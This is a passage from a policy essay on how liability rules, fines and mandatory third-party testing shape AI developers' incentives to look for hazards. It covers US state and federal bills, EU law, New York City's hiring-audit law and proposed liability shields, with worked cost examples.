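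Another California law from 2025, SB 243, is more useful for companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and to publish details of it. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Injured users can sue under the law for at least $1,000 per violation.

Both SB 53 and RAISE penalise a developer for breaking its own promises, which gives it a reason to promise less. Their fines are also small. Even if the company in the $100m example were certain to pay SB 53's maximum fine for not testing, the cost of not testing would rise only from $6m to $7m, still less than the $10m cost of testing. The European fine is much larger. It could reach $300m for a company with a turnover of $10bn, so even a 2% chance of paying it would add $6m to the cost of not testing.

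Three proposals in Congress would do more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

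The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The models would have to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an outline that adds incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

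In Hashim and colleagues' account, only SAFE has a liability rule. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which sounds closer to strict liability than to negligence. A business could benefit if an AI agent broke into its systems, but a teenager who was using the chatbot himself may not count as a third party. Lori Trahan, the sponsor of FRONTIER, has put liability in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). MONITOR and FRONTIER would affect lawsuits mainly by producing test results written by someone other than the developer.

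| Law or proposal | What the developer must do | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Document the design, test for serious risks, report incidents | The EU's AI Office, on request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
| US Rule 37(e) | Keep electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit | The other side in the suit | From repairing the harm to losing the case |
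| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclose evidence when a court orders it | The court and the injured person | Court presumes a defect |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents | The public and a state office | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and a state office | Up to $1m, then $3m |
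| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Admit government testers and meet federal standards | The government | Blocked release, civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Obtain approval before release | Independent verifiers and the regulator | No release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Undergo outside evaluation | Independent verifiers and the regulator | Government can block a dangerous model |

Outside testing may arrive before any of these bills pass. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

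### Ramakrishnan's four penalties

Legislatures could also leave testing voluntary and punish companies that had not done it when something went wrong. Ramakrishnan sets out four ways to do this, all of which start with a developer that has wrongfully injured somebody:

- It pays extra damages or a penalty if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident, or did not take reasonable steps to.
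- It pays extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk at regular intervals.
- After a catastrophe, its officers and directors are personally liable if it had not hired such outsiders.
- After a catastrophe, the company, its officers or both pay more if it had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and the precaution could plausibly have prevented the disaster.

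These penalties reverse the usual role of punitive damages, which fall mainly on companies that knew of a danger. In the $100m example, testing and not testing would cost the same if a company that skipped the test had to pay only one and two-thirds times the harm, since 0.2 × 0.3 × $167m is $10m. Ordinary double damages would raise the cost of not testing to $12m, so the company would test.

If victims can trace the harm only 5% of the time instead of 30%, not testing costs the developer only $1m, and the court would have to multiply damages by ten. Extra damages also don't deter a developer that could not pay even the basic award. Making executives personally liable is an attempt to deal with this. An executive could not pay for a catastrophe either, but might care more about losing a house than about the company going bankrupt.

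Ramakrishnan thinks all four are worth considering, but doubts that any change to the liability rules can adequately offset the reasons they give a developer not to investigate, especially for harms large enough to bankrupt the company. He therefore also wants compulsory investigation and independent checks before anyone gets hurt. The argument is convincing for an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control. It is weaker for a chatbot that talks to a teenager, because the log shows which product was involved and the company can afford to pay. In that case, extra damages for not looking might offset much of the incentive not to investigate.

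His fourth proposal would let the most careful developer set the standard for the rest, without waiting for a regulator to write one. But developers that wanted to avoid the penalty might agree that none of them should be the first to raise the standard.

### Complying without finding out

A company that has to test can still choose a test that it expects to pass. Suppose the law requires a test but does not say how thorough it must be. The company picks a narrow one that also costs $1m but finds the hazard only 10% of the time. If the test misses the hazard, the company can say that it tested, and its chance of having to pay stays at 0.3. Its expected cost is

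$1m + 0.2 × (0.1 × $45m + 0.9 × 0.3 × $100m) = $7.3m

The thorough test would cost the company $10m, so it chooses the narrow one. Society's expected cost is then $1m + 0.2 × (0.1 × $50m + 0.9 × $100m), or $20m, the same as if nobody had tested. The thorough test is cheaper for the company only if a company that relied on a narrow test has to pay more than 45% of the time. So either a jury afterwards or a regulator beforehand has to judge the quality of the test.

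That is hard to do for AI. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend, and that experts agree little about the main risks. If a regulator prescribed the engineer's 400 conversations as a test, developers would soon train their chatbots to pass those 400.

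The choice of tester also matters. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), the Federation of American Scientists complained that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they had picked. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. But labs could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). An evaluator paid this way may still want the client to hire it again. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make a dangerous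 release legally harder to stop than it is now.

Supporters of outside verifiers answer that government rules would become outdated too quickly. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, who wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could also reward the verifier that asks the fewest questions, unless it faces real consequences for bad outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently than a private industry starting from scratch. The government would need enough staff to keep up with every release. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups asked for mandatory, independent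 audits and standards set by the government.

New York City has tried requiring audits, with poor results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it each year for race and sex bias, to post the results and to notify applicants. For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 posted audits and 13 notices.

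The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide whether theirs does. An employer that has a manager glance at the scores can conclude that the law does not apply, and it does not have to report this to anyone. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has no such software or has decided not to count it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

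Nearly all the posted audits reported an impact ratio above 0.8. The ratio compares how often the software selects applicants from different groups. If it picks 40 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The good scores might mean that hiring software is fair or, as Wright and colleagues suggest, that employers used their discretion over whether the law covered them. An employer with a bad score had a reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it to sue.

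Employers had little reason to worry about enforcement. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though each day can count as a separate violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

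The study covers one city in the law's first year, and the students could see only what employers had posted. But it shows why a law that requires testing has to define clearly who is covered. SB 53 does this with thresholds for computing power and revenue, which are harder to argue about than "substantially assists". The AI Act gives providers some discretion over whether a system is high-risk, but a provider that decides its system is not high-risk has to document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

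### The argument that good records pay for themselves

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records reduce, rather than increase, a responsible developer's legal exposure, because courts judge a company against reasonable practice and the records show that it met or exceeded that standard. Voluntary standards already carry weight in deciding what is reasonable, and so does common sense. A developer therefore cannot safely rely on matching its rivals' poor practices. In a 1932 case over lost barges, a court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radio receivers, even though most tugs lacked them, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

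Kierans and colleagues' best evidence comes from nuclear power. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and reported that comprehensive records of good governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. The other main example is aviation software, where standards require developers to document and trace their work from start to finish. Kierans and colleagues say this helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

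The $100m example leaves out part of this benefit by assuming that the company is never sued over a product without the hazard. Families may sue over deaths that the chatbot did not cause, and a testing record would help the company defend itself. The product is free of the hazard 80% of the time. If the record saved the company an average of $5m whenever the hazard was absent, the expected saving would be $4m, enough to close the gap between testing and not testing. A company that is often sued for things it did not do should therefore test, even if it has no duty to.

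Better records help much less when the hazard is real and the repair is expensive. If thorough documentation cut from 0.5 to 0.1 the chance of paying for the harm that remains after a fix, the cost of testing would fall only from $10m to $9.2m. Unlike AI developers, nuclear operators and aircraft makers also cannot operate or sell without a regulator's approval. Since they have to produce the records anyway, their experience shows that good records are better than bad ones, but not that a company free to keep none would choose to keep them.

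Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that required records can become empty. Research they cite found that Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while engaging in "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Kierans and colleagues want developers to document the trade-offs they make and their reasons for them. Such a record is much harder to fake than a checklist, but it is also the kind that hurt Ford.

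### Shields for companies that test

Some lawmakers want to reward developers for safety work instead of punishing them for neglecting it. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1bn of property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, although it would have received the same protection. One of its representatives called such protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

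The criticism is fair, because the bill would reward publication rather than good testing. If the narrow test and a published report were enough to qualify for the shield, the company in the $100m example would pay nothing for a hazard it missed. The expected cost of choosing the narrow test would be $1m + 0.2 × 0.1 × $40m, or $1.8m, against $9m for the thorough test. The shield would therefore increase the saving from choosing the narrow test from $2.7m to $7.2m.

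A limit on damages has a different flaw, which is that it can lead a company to test for hazards without fixing them. Kierans and colleagues suggest a cap modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, with a federal body certifying the labs' safety practices. They concede that a cap does not reduce the harm itself. Suppose a company that tests and documents its work never has to pay more than $30m in total. If it finds the hazard and leaves it alone, it expects to pay 0.7 × $30m, or $21m, which is less than the $40m fix. Testing now costs it $1m + 0.2 × $21m, or $5.2m, so it prefers testing to ignorance, but it files the result and leaves any hazard unfixed.

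The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have protected developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products. In return, developers would have had to publish their evaluation results and the instructions that shape a model's behaviour. The bill would thus have rewarded developers for stating a model's objective in readable form, instead of penalising them for it. But it would not have protected developers whose customers were teenagers, or required anyone to check that the model followed the instructions.

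The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a developer's other duties would get their consequences from liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour. The example mostly supports this. Once failing to test counts as negligence, the company tests whenever the fix costs less than $60m. Complete immunity for hazards that it finds and repairs would raise that limit to $65m. If the fix costs less than $60m, the company would test anyway, so immunity would only save it $1m at the expense of the people whom the repaired product still injures.
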